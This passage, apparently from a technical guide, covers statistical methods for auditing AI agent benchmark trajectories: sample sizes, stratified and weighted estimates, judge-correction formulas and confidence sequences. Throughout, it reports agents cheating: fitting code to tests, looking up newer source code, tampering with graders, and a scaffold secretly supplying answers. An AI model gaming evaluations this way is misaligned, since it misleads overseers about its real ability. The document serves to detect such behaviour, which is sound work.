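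The equivalent safeguard for PACE is to run the agent on a random sample of the real tasks. Fifty tasks from SWE-bench Verified would cost about $76 at $1.52 each. For an agent that solves 60% of tasks, the standard error would be 6.6 points, so the sample could detect a 20-point error in the predicted score but not a five-point one. The auditor would also have 50 trajectories to read.

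## Sampling trajectories to find failures and estimate their rate

Reading trajectories takes so long that most auditors read only a sample. Finding out whether a failure ever happens requires far fewer trajectories than estimating how often it happens. If 5% of trajectories contain the failure, an auditor who reads 59 at random has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but needs to read about 456 to estimate its frequency to within two percentage points.

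### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

Suppose a share *p* of an agent's trajectories contain some failure, such as tampering with the grader, and the auditor reads *n* of them at random. Each one is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

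| Share of trajectories with the failure | Trajectories to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These sample sizes are for finding at least one example of a failure. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least two examples, to check that the first wasn't a fluke, has to read 93 trajectories if the failure occurs in 5% of them.

The formula assumes an endless supply of trajectories, but a full run produces a fixed list. If 5 of 500 trajectories contain the failure, the chance that a sample of *n* misses all five is

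(500 − *n*)/500 × (499 − *n*)/499 × (498 − *n*)/498 × (497 − *n*)/497 × (496 − *n*)/496

This drops below 5% at *n* = 225, compared with 299 in the table. The correction matters only when the sample is a large part of the list. If 25 of the 500 contain the failure, the auditor needs 56 trajectories instead of 59. If only one does, the auditor needs 475.

Real failures can be rare enough that a small random sample would probably miss them. CAISI searched its logs of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found five that o4-mini had passed with code fitted to the tests, and two on which o3 had looked up a newer version of the software it was supposed to fix. Someone reading at random would need to read 224 of o4-mini's trajectories, or 387 of o3's, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case.

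If the auditor finds nothing, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure's frequency. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly

95% upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

Thirty clean trajectories therefore still allow a failure rate of about 10%, and 300 allow about 1%.

All of this assumes that whoever reads a trajectory recognises the failure in it. AISI treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. If an auditor recognises only 70% of failures, a failure that occurs in 5% of trajectories will be noticed in only 3.5% of them, and the auditor must read 85 trajectories instead of 59 to have the same chance of finding it.

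### How the sample size varies between agents

Published failure rates can help an auditor choose a sample size. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

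| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs to read for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |

Reading five runs of each model would almost certainly reveal cheating by Grok 4.7, but would have only about a 4% chance of revealing any by GPT-6.2 Astra. An auditor could easily conclude that Astra never cheats.

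The rates are uncertain. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the required sample is between 37 and 249 runs. An average rate can also hide failures that are concentrated in a few scenarios. If all of Astra's cheating happened in one of the 25 scenarios, the rate there would be 20%, and 14 runs of that scenario would probably reveal it, but runs of the other 24 never would.

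Rates from one audit may not apply to another, even on the same benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and a later study found it in 3.4% of successful trajectories. Kouremetis's team audited 1,518 trajectories from 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under the ordinary prompt. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of cheating, an auditor would need to sample 998 logs at the first rate, 87 successful trajectories at the second, or 7 passes at the third.

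Part of the gap comes from what each audit counted. Only 41.5% of rollouts under the ordinary prompt passed, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all those rollouts. The models and search methods also differed. An auditor with no reason to trust the higher figure should plan for the lower one.

### The price of separate claims

An auditor who reads 59 random trajectories from a pool of six agents can find a failure that affects 5% of the pool's trajectories. The auditor learns little about any one agent, because each contributes only about ten trajectories, and ten clean trajectories are still consistent with a failure rate of 26%. To find a failure that affects 5% of each agent's trajectories, the auditor needs 59 from each agent, or 354 in all. At ten minutes per trajectory, this increases the reading time from about 10 hours to 59.

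Even then, the 95% applies to one agent at a time. If all six agents had the failure, the auditor would catch all six only 74% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 93 trajectories per agent, or 558 in total.

The work also grows in proportion to the number of benchmarks. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can run nine scaffolds on 23 benchmarks. Making a separate claim about each of the 207 combinations would require reading 12,213 trajectories, which would take about 2,000 hours.

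Spreading a small budget over many groups can leave most of them without a usable result. In a simulation with 48 groups, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) found that 600 human labels gave usable results only for groups that held 20.9% of the target trajectories. An estimate built group by group had an average error of 0.188, which fell only to 0.077 with 4,800 labels. Labelling a random 12% of the target trajectories and combining those labels with an automated judge's reduced the error to about 0.02, but this produced one overall estimate rather than one for each group. Auditors should therefore decide which claims are worth the labelling budget before labelling begins.

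### Reading across agents or across tasks

Two trajectories from the same task often fail for the same reason, so the second adds less information than a trajectory from a new task. Suppose the auditor reads *m* trajectories per task, and *r* is the correlation between them. It is 0 if a failure in one says nothing about the others and 1 if they always fail together. Compared with independent trajectories, the variance of the estimated rate is larger by a factor of

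design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Suppose the auditor reads six agents' trajectories on each of ten tasks, 60 in all. For a defect in the task itself, *r* might be 0.9. The design effect is then 5.5, and the 60 trajectories give about as much information as 11 independent ones. For a fault in the agents' behavior that depends little on the task, *r* might be 0.1, and the 60 are equivalent to 40 independent ones. Reading one trajectory from each of 60 tasks avoids this loss, so it is the better way to estimate a rate or find a first example.

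Reading every agent's trajectory on one task also helps show whether the task or the agent caused a failure. CAISI caught GPT-4o crashing a server in CVE-Bench instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability, but that trajectory alone couldn't show whether other agents would find a shortcut too. Comparing models showed that several CVE-Bench tasks had loopholes that more than one model used, so the benchmark needed fixing.

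The SWE-bench cases described above look more like habits of individual agents. Only o3 looked up newer code that helped it pass, and only o4-mini passed by fitting its code to the tests. To learn how common such a habit is, the auditor should read that agent's trajectories on many tasks, since other agents' attempts at the same task would add little.

An auditor can sensibly start by reading one trajectory per task, rotating through the agents. When a failure turns up, the auditor reads other agents' trajectories on that task and the same agent's trajectories on other tasks. These additional trajectories help explain the failure but don't belong in the estimate of its rate, because the auditor chose them after seeing the failure.

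When some clustering is unavoidable, capping the number of outputs per task limits the loss of precision. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office work, checked its automated judges on a sample of 240 agent outputs with at most two per task, so the design effect couldn't exceed 2.

### Dividing the reading between strata

A simple random sample can by bad luck include very few trajectories from an important group. Stratified sampling prevents this by fixing how many come from each stratum. The simplest plan takes the same share of every stratum, much like Huang's coverage rule for tasks. An auditor who wants the most precise overall rate for a given number of hours can do better by reading more where strata are large, where verdicts vary, and where reading is quick:

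number to read from a stratum ∝ *N* × *S* / √*c*

*N* is the number of trajectories in the stratum, *c* is the reading time for each, and *S* is the standard deviation of the result. For a failure with frequency *p*, *S* is √[*p*(1 − *p*)]. The auditor doesn't know *p* in advance, so they guess it or estimate it from a small pilot sample.

Suppose six agents have each attempted 500 tasks, and the auditor has 40 hours to estimate how many of the 3,000 verdicts are wrong. The formula gives the numbers in the "Read" column, and the findings in the next column are invented.

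| Stratum | Trajectories | Guessed share wrong | Minutes each | Read | Found wrong | Each one read stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 1,800 | 2% | 10 | 81 | 2 | 22.2 |
| Failures with a final answer | 900 | 20% | 10 | 115 | 23 | 7.8 |
| Failures at the step limit | 300 | 5% | 40 | 11 | 1 | 27.3 |

If the guesses are right, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. Sampling the same share of each stratum would give 1.8 points for the same 40 hours, and reducing that to 1.5 would take over a third more reading.

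The auditor found 26 wrong verdicts in 207 trajectories, or 12.6%. But the sample deliberately contains too many failures with a final answer, where errors are common. To correct for this, the auditor divides each finding by the probability of having selected that trajectory, a method known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated number wrong = sum of 1 / (selection probability) over the wrong verdicts found

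The two wrong successes count for 22.2 each, the 23 wrong failures for 7.8 each, and the last one for 27.3. The total is about 252 of 3,000, or 8.4%.

If the auditor guesses that a stratum has no errors, the formula allocates no reading to it, so every stratum needs a minimum. *EvoCowork* uses such minimums. It first draws 15 outputs from each of four difficulty levels within each type of work. It then divides each level into four bands by automatic score and takes at least two outputs from every non-empty band. Zero scores have their own band because a judge's error matters most there.

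Reading the same number of outputs from each difficulty level makes the levels easy to compare but distorts the overall average. The easiest and hardest levels each have 72 outputs per type of work, and the two middle levels each have 108. An output read from a middle level should therefore count 1.5 times as much in the overall rate as one from the easiest or hardest level. The minimum for each score band also changes an output's chance of being read, so the weights must be calculated separately for each band.

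### Targeted searches

An auditor who needs examples rather than a rate can look where failures are likely. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents by trial and error, describes audits of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions at a time across 147 training environments. A program scans the sessions for suspicious activity, such as commands that open the grader's files or download from code-hosting sites. It also checks for many sessions with exactly the same score, which usually means that a constant answer earns some credit. The team then reconstructs what the agent submitted in the three best sessions of each environment. These 441 sessions are at most 4.4% of the total, but a successful exploit would be most visible in them.

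*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes a more flexible search. Their tool, Meerkat, groups similar trajectories, and a model then explores the groups, comparing trajectories and looking more closely wherever something seems wrong. Meerkat found nearly four times as many shortcuts on Cybench as earlier audits.

Meerkat also examined 364 trajectories from the leading entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0's public leaderboard and found that the scaffold was secretly giving the agent answers in an instruction file. A few confirmed examples were enough to discredit the score. Stein and colleagues then replaced the results of the trajectories that referred to this file with those of the next-best entry that used the same model. The pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and the entry dropped from first place to 14th.

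The usual sampling weights can't convert the number of cases found this way into an overall rate, because nobody knows how likely the search was to select each trajectory. In one difficult test, Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. Only one of the ten runs at the lowest level ranked the trajectories with failures better than chance, compared with five of the ten at the highest. The number of cases found therefore depends on reasoning effort and luck as well as on the agents' behavior.

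The auditor can keep most of the benefit of targeting by setting in advance the probability of reading each trajectory. Suppose a scan flags 100 of 3,000 trajectories. The auditor reads all 100 and finds cheating in 40, then reads a random one in 20 of the other 2,900 (145 trajectories) and finds cheating in two. Each of the 40 flagged cases counts once and each of the other two counts 20 times, so the estimate is 80 trajectories, or 2.7%. Half of that estimate comes from two findings, so the 95% interval for the unflagged part is wide, at about 5 to 140 cases. A larger random sample of the unflagged trajectories would be the best use of any remaining time.

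The same reasoning applies when an audit feeds back into training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compares targeted and random checks during training. In one random design, a reliable checker examines each passing answer with a fixed probability *p*, and the training program divides the correction for any shortcut found by *p*. The average reward then matches what a full audit would have produced. This weighting can't account for a trajectory that had no chance of selection, such as the fourth-best session of an environment in the *Avalon-M1* reconstructions.

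### An audit of 150 recorded failures

Dong and colleagues audited computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop software, using only saved trajectories that the benchmarks had marked as failures. For the four web benchmarks, they shuffled each agent's trajectories and drew from the agents in turn until they had 24 or 25 per benchmark. For the desktop benchmark OSWorld, they took 20 failures from each of three agents, rotating through the types of application. They used eight of the 158 trajectories to test their labelling rules and audited the remaining 150.

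Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every trajectory. They disagreed on 74, but only about 11 of these disagreements were about whether the verdict was right, and the rest were about why the agent had failed. Two groups of people then labelled all 74, plus 30 chosen at random from those the models agreed on, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. For trajectories that people reviewed, the final label was the one they agreed on, or the majority vote if they differed. For the other 46, it was the label both models had given.

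| Benchmark | Failures audited | Valid result rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office administration) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
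| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 95% interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%. This is good evidence that wrong failure verdicts are common enough to matter, but the rates for single benchmarks are much less certain. WorkArena had none in 24, but its true rate could still be as high as about 12%. WebArena had five in 23, which is consistent with a rate from about 10% to 42%. Dong and colleagues warn against treating the separate rates as precise estimates.

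The overall figure also depends on the team's quotas, which made OSWorld 38% of the sample. In an evaluation where half the failures came from WorkArena and the rest were split equally among the other four benchmarks, the same benchmark rates would give 9.3%. If all the failures came from WebArena and AssistantBench, the figure would be 21.7%. An auditor applying these results to another evaluation should weight each benchmark's rate by its share of that evaluation's failures. Rotating through the agents affects the rate within each benchmark in a similar way, because an agent with many failures contributes about as many trajectories as one with few.

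The interval assumes the 150 trajectories are independent, which they may not be. The table counts two OSWorld trajectories as broken, but the paper describes only one impossible OSWorld task, so both probably came from that task. If the design effect were 1.5, the sample would give as much precision as 100 independent trajectories, and the interval would widen to about 10% to 24%.

Disagreement between readers adds uncertainty that sampling formulas don't include. On the 104 trajectories that everyone labelled, Claude Sonnet marked 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each marked 13.5%, and the other human group marked 20.2%. Those 104 include every case on which the models disagreed, so the spread on an ordinary sample would probably be smaller. The overall rate also depends on the five unclear trajectories, and would be 18.7% if all five verdicts were wrong.

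The audit sampled only failures, so it gives no information about false successes, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to correct a score. Wang and colleagues found that ABA's trajectory mode also flagged serious faults on tasks that agents had passed. On most benchmarks that ABA audited in both modes, these flagged passes made up at least as large a share of tasks as in static mode.

For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 random trajectories that human annotators had marked as successes and judged eight of them (27%) to be failures, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 44%. The trajectories came from the collection that supplied Dong and colleagues' web trajectories. This estimate rests on one reviewer's judgement, and it measures errors in human labels rather than in the benchmarks' own graders.

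Even so, errors of this size could change whether a correction raises or lowers the solve rate. Suppose an agent passes 300 of 500 tasks, a solve rate of 60%. If 10.7% of its 200 failures were valid results that the grader rejected, as in Dong and colleagues' sample, correcting them would raise the rate to 64%. If 27% of its 300 successes were also false, correcting both kinds of error would lower the rate to 48%.

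## Correcting an automated judge with a random human check

An automated judge can label every trajectory in an evaluation, but its errors distort the solve rate. If people check a random sample of those trajectories, the auditor can estimate how far off the judge's total is and correct it. The correction works even with a poor judge, although the result is less precise.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

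Suppose a judge labels one agent's 1,000 trajectories and passes 600 of them. People then check a random 100. They find 10 false passes, where the agent had really failed, and two false failures. The judge therefore passed eight too many per 100, and the corrected solve rate is

60% − (10 − 2)/100 = 60% − 8% = 52%

False passes and false failures partly cancel in the estimate, but both add to its uncertainty. Score each checked trajectory +1 for a false pass, −1 for a false failure and 0 if the judge was right. The average score is 0.08 and the variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. Since people checked a tenth of a fixed list,

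standard error = √(0.1136/100 × 0.9) = 3.2 percentage points

Without the judge, the 100 human labels would give a standard error of 4.7 points. People would have to check about 196 trajectories to reduce it to 3.2. At ten minutes per trajectory, using the judge saves them 16 hours.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It dates from 2023, and a tuned version followed in 2024, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). The tuned version gives the judge a weight *λ*:

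estimate = human pass rate + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on all trajectories − judge's pass rate on the checked ones)

A weight of 1 gives the simple subtraction above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight in the example is about 0.78, which lowers the standard error to 3.0 points. Tuning matters more with a bad judge, because the simple subtraction can then be less precise than the human labels alone.

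Using more judge labels reduces the number of human checks needed, but only up to a point. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many are needed from *R*², the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's labels predict. Suppose *R*² is 0.7 and the auditor wants the precision of 200 human labels. If the judge labels 2,000 trajectories, people need to check 65. Having the judge label more trajectories can't bring that number below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60. In the earlier example, *R*² is about 0.59.

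### Checking some trajectories more often than others

An auditor may want people to check some kinds of trajectory more often, such as those the judge passed. The estimate then has to account for the different probabilities. Augmented inverse-probability weighting does this by adding predictions to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimate = (1/*N*) × sum over all trajectories of [ *m* + (*R*/*φ*)(*Y* − *m*) ]

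Here *N* is the number of trajectories. For each trajectory, *m* is the predicted chance that it truly succeeded, based on the judge's verdict and perhaps features such as length. *R* is 1 if a person checked the trajectory and 0 if not, *φ* is the probability that a person checks it, and *Y* is the human label, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The first *m* is the prediction for each trajectory. The rest of the formula is zero for unchecked trajectories. For a checked one, it is the prediction's error multiplied by the number of trajectories the checked one represents. In the worked example, *m* is the judge's verdict and *φ* is 0.1, so the total is 600 + 10 × (2 − 10) = 520 successes.

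A wrong prediction doesn't bias the result. Suppose an agent failed a task, the model predicted an 80% chance of success, and the probability of a check is 10%. Nine times in ten, nobody checks the trajectory and it contributes 0.8. One time in ten, a person finds the failure and it contributes 0.8 − 0.8/0.1 = −7.2. The average contribution is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−7.2) = 0

which is the correct value for a failure. If the model had predicted 30%, the two contributions would be 0.3 and −2.7, and they would also average zero. Better predictions only make the contributions vary less.

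This protection comes from the random selection. When data are missing for unknown reasons, Kim explains, researchers have to model those reasons and may get them wrong. Here the auditor sets each trajectory's probability of human review, so it is known exactly. The estimate can still be biased if readers don't follow those probabilities, for example by skipping the longest trajectories when they are tired. The prediction for a trajectory also must not use that trajectory's own human label, so the auditor divides the trajectories into groups and predicts each group's labels with a model fitted to the other groups.

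*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the agreed limits of a job, sampled trajectories for human review with unequal probabilities. People labelled 100 trajectories that had failed a mechanical check, 50 that the judge had flagged as violations and 50 that it had not. They confirmed 36 of the flags and found no violations among the unflagged trajectories. The team then reweighted the results to match the full set of trajectories that had failed the check. Finding no missed violations in a sample of 50 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6% among the unflagged trajectories in that set.

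### Using a pilot to direct the checks

As with strata, the most precise plan is to check more often where outcomes vary more. The probability of a check should be proportional to √[*m*(1 − *m*)], which is largest for the most uncertain trajectories. The auditor doesn't yet know *m*, so people first check a pilot sample, a small random one in which every trajectory has the same chance of selection. The auditor uses the results to estimate *m* for each kind of trajectory and set the probabilities for the rest. Every trajectory needs a minimum probability, because one with a 0.1% chance of a check would count a thousand times if checked.

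The gain is usually small. Suppose the 100 checks in the worked example covered 60 of the judge's passes, of which 50 were right, and 40 of its failures, of which 38 were right. The ideal plan would check 72 passes and 28 failures, and would reduce the standard error only from 3.0 to 2.9 points. The square root keeps the checking probabilities fairly close together, so a failure verdict that is 95% likely to be right is still checked at more than half the rate of a pass that is 83% likely to be right.

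Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee found much the same in simulations for *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. Checking every trajectory with equal probability gave a variance 7.7% above the ideal, which makes the standard error less than 4% larger. With a pilot, the variance was still 7.6% above the ideal for 20,000 trajectories and 1.8% above it for 500,000. HAL's entire collection has fewer than 30,000 rollouts, so a pilot would reduce the variance very little for most auditors.

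Kim finds a larger saving when the judge is much more reliable on one group than on another. With an *R*² of 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, checking the groups with unequal probabilities reduced the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%. With 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction was barely 2%. Equal probabilities are simpler and a sensible default unless the judge is nearly useless on an identifiable group.

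### Why one error rate doesn't suit every agent

Auditors often try to save human work by measuring the judge's errors once and reusing them for every agent. They need two numbers: *sensitivity*, the share of true successes that the judge passes, and *specificity*, the share of true failures that it rejects. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives

corrected rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

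In the worked example, the judge passed 50 of 52 true successes and rejected 38 of 48 true failures, so its sensitivity is 96% and its specificity 79%. The Rogan–Gladen formula again gives 52%, but it is less precise than the subtraction even for this one agent. By the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the standard error for similar tasks in general would be 3.7 points with the subtraction, 4.7 with Rogan–Gladen and 5.0 with the human labels alone.

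Reusing the two numbers for another agent causes a worse problem. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 web trajectories from four agents and compared these labels with those of 12 automated judges. The table gives success rates on WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | +9.0 points |
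| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | +7.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | +5.2 points |

The judge ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. A shared correction can't fix this, because it stretches and shifts every score in the same way, which keeps the agents in the same order as long as the correction's denominator is positive. Each agent attempted at most 100 of these tasks, so chance may explain part of the differences.

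Trajectory length may be one reason for such differences. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee quote an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges' sensitivity fell from 84–88% on the shortest third of trajectories to 18–48% on those that were long or had reached a limit. They didn't rerun that analysis, and Lù and colleagues don't report accuracy by length, so the size of the drop is unconfirmed. Lù and colleagues do report that the GPT-4o judge recognised 89% of successes on WebArena but only 56% on WorkArena++, which has more complex office tasks that differ from WebArena's in more than length.

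There is independent evidence that long trajectories are hard to judge. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges picked the better of two trajectories. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. The shop trajectory has 54,000 tokens.

A judge's error rate can also vary between agents for reasons other than trajectory length. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge code changes by 35 agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw only the task and the final change, so trajectory length couldn't directly affect their verdicts. GPT-5 mini still accepted between 9.5% and 90% of an agent's failed changes, depending on the agent. All three judges tended to accept more of the stronger agents' failures, even on the same tasks. Li found the same pattern with eight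 further agent configurations in OpenHands.

### How large the error from a shared correction can be

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee derive the error that remains after a shared correction. They assume that the judge's errors depend only on the trajectory and its true outcome, and not on the agent's name. If *θ* is the agent's true solve rate, *s* and *t* are the judge's sensitivity and specificity for that agent, and *s*₀ and *t*₀ are the shared values, then

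bias = [ *θ*(*s* − *s*₀) + (1 − *θ*)(*t*₀ − *t*) ] / (*s*₀ + *t*₀ − 1)

Suppose the shared sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. These values are correct for agent A, which solves 50% of its tasks. Agent B solves 60%, but it produces longer trajectories, on which the judge's sensitivity is 70%. The bias for B is 0.6 × (−0.2)/0.8 = −15 points. B's corrected score is therefore 45%, below A's 50%, although B is the better agent.

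*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* compares the methods in a semi-synthetic test with four agents. The shared correction used the judge's true average error rates, so it had no sampling error. It was still biased by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Its 95% intervals contained the true solve rate only 1.6% of the time. When humans checked a random sample of each agent's trajectories and the estimates used augmented weighting, the bias stayed below 0.3 points. The intervals contained the true rate 93.9% of the time with equal checking probabilities and 95.0% with probabilities based on uncertainty. Because the test involved no live judge, it is better evidence for the mathematics than for the size of the problem in practice.

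Li found that, with real judges, correcting a new agent version with error rates from its predecessor raised the average error in the measured difference between the two versions from 3.8 points to 19.5. The correction increased the error in 59 of 60 combinations of judge and version pair. Much of the increase came from the formula's denominator, which was typically between 0.19 and 0.38, so dividing by it multiplied any mismatch by about three to five.

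An auditor could instead measure separate error rates for each kind of trajectory, but this takes many labels. In the earlier simulation, which grouped trajectories into 48 kinds by length, task type and number of tool calls, even 4,800 labels left a much larger error than randomly checking 12% of the target trajectories. The paper doesn't report the number of target trajectories, so the comparison doesn't show which design needs fewer labels.

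Using more judges isn't a reliable substitute for people either. If a judge recognises successes on long trajectories only 40% of the time, a majority vote over several independent answers recognises even fewer. In theory, one can estimate the error rates of three different judges without human labels, but only if their mistakes are independent. In another simulation, the average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' mistakes became more alike. A random 10% human check kept it below one point throughout.

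### Comparing two versions and ranking several agents

A judge saves less human work when comparing two versions of an agent than when estimating one solve rate. The two versions usually solve most of the same tasks, so few tasks help to separate them. In Li's simulated audits of 80 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions was 14.9 points wide with the reference labels alone and 14.2 with a tuned correction. The untuned subtraction widened it to 19.8. Concentrating the checks on tasks where the judge gave the two versions different verdicts didn't help, with an interval 15.0 points wide.

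Li also estimates how many tasks an auditor must check to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. On a 500-task benchmark where the versions' outcomes differ on a quarter of the tasks, the auditor would need to check 305 tasks without a judge or 276 with a fairly good one. A claim about future tasks in general would require 778 tasks without a judge or 613 with one, both more than the benchmark contains.

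A judge can rank a whole leaderboard well and still mislead an auditor about close pairs. In Li's data, the judges' rankings of the 35 agents agreed fairly well with the test results. But in eight of the 33 cases where the tests couldn't separate two versions, the judge's labels alone indicated a clear improvement. Not all the usual measures of judge quality help in choosing a judge for ranking. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges on 24 combinations of model and benchmark. A judge's F1 score, which penalises both false passes and missed successes, closely tracked how well it ranked agents, but its precision, the share of its passes that are right, did not.

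A range of possible ranks reflects the uncertainty in the data better than a single rank. Among *K* agents, an agent's best possible rank is one plus the number of agents shown to be better. Its worst possible rank is *K* minus the number shown to be worse. If two of six agents are clearly better than agent B and one is clearly worse, B ranks between third and fifth.

The tests behind these ranges must limit the chance of any false claim across all pairs of agents and account for related tasks. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulates eight equally good agents on 400 tasks from 40 code repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 18.8% of simulations, which fell to 3.5% when each repository was treated as the unit.

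### Stopping when the result looks clear

An auditor who receives human checks one at a time may want to stop as soon as the interval excludes, say, a 50% solve rate. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the auditor calculates it once, at a point planned in advance. If the auditor recalculates it after every check, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value rises above 5%.

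Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 trajectories and recalculated the interval after each trajectory. Ordinary intervals contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits. A *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals designed to contain the true rate every time, did so in 99.5%. Its final interval was wider on average than the ordinary one, so the auditor needs more checks for the same precision.

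The sequence comes from a betting game in which a gambler starts with $1 and bets against one candidate value for the solve rate. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. If the candidate is wrong, the money tends to grow as evidence accumulates. At any moment, the interval contains every candidate against which the gambler has not yet reached $20. The auditor can change the checking probabilities and predictions during the audit, provided each choice uses only earlier results.

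The guarantee requires a stable solve rate, which in practice means a frozen agent and independently drawn tasks. It doesn't hold if the developer updates the agent during the audit, if the tasks come in related groups, or if the auditor works through a small fixed benchmark, where the next task depends on which ones remain. The ordinary correction from 60% to 52% still works on such a benchmark if the auditor sets the number of checks in advance.

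*CELEUS* (2026) provides a confidence sequence for a fixed pool. The method draws items without replacement, uses predictions for those that remain, and stops when the interval reaches a chosen width. In tests on language models, it reached that width with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than earlier methods. A claim about similar tasks in general needs an additional margin, which depends on the size of the pool and not on how many trajectories people check. For 500 tasks, with half of the 5% error allowance set aside for it, this margin is 6.6 points on each side.

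### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If people make the same mistake as the judge, their labels match and the correction leaves the mistake in place. Experts do not always agree on the right label. On the trajectories that two experts labelled for *AgentRewardBench*, they agreed on success or failure 89.3% of the time.

Human labeling errors do the most harm when they mostly go in one direction. In the human labels reviewed for *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an expert rejected 27% of the recorded successes. If 27% of the successes people recorded in the worked example were also wrong, and they had missed no real ones, the real solve rate would be 38% instead of 52%. The standard error of 3.2 points doesn't include this bias, and checking more trajectories in the same way wouldn't reduce the bias.

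Test results can also be wrong. Li gave another model the reference solution and asked it to review code changes that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted. The model disagreed with the test result on 23.4% of them. It may be wrong too, but some of the changes that the judges seemed to have wrongly accepted were probably valid solutions.

People and judges may also define success differently. On TAU-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o scored nine points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet when graded on the final state of the database, but 17.8 points above it when graded by GPT-6 Sol. The benchmark's policy forbids an agent from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke that rule in every conversation, but the database check doesn't cover it. Almost a third of the reasons GPT-6 Sol gave for rejecting Claude conversations that had passed the database check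 cited the rule.

Auditors need to decide before labelling whether breaking a rule counts as a failure, and give the human labellers and the automated judge the same written definition. Having a second person independently label a random sample of the checked trajectories shows how often people disagree, but not where both make the same mistake.
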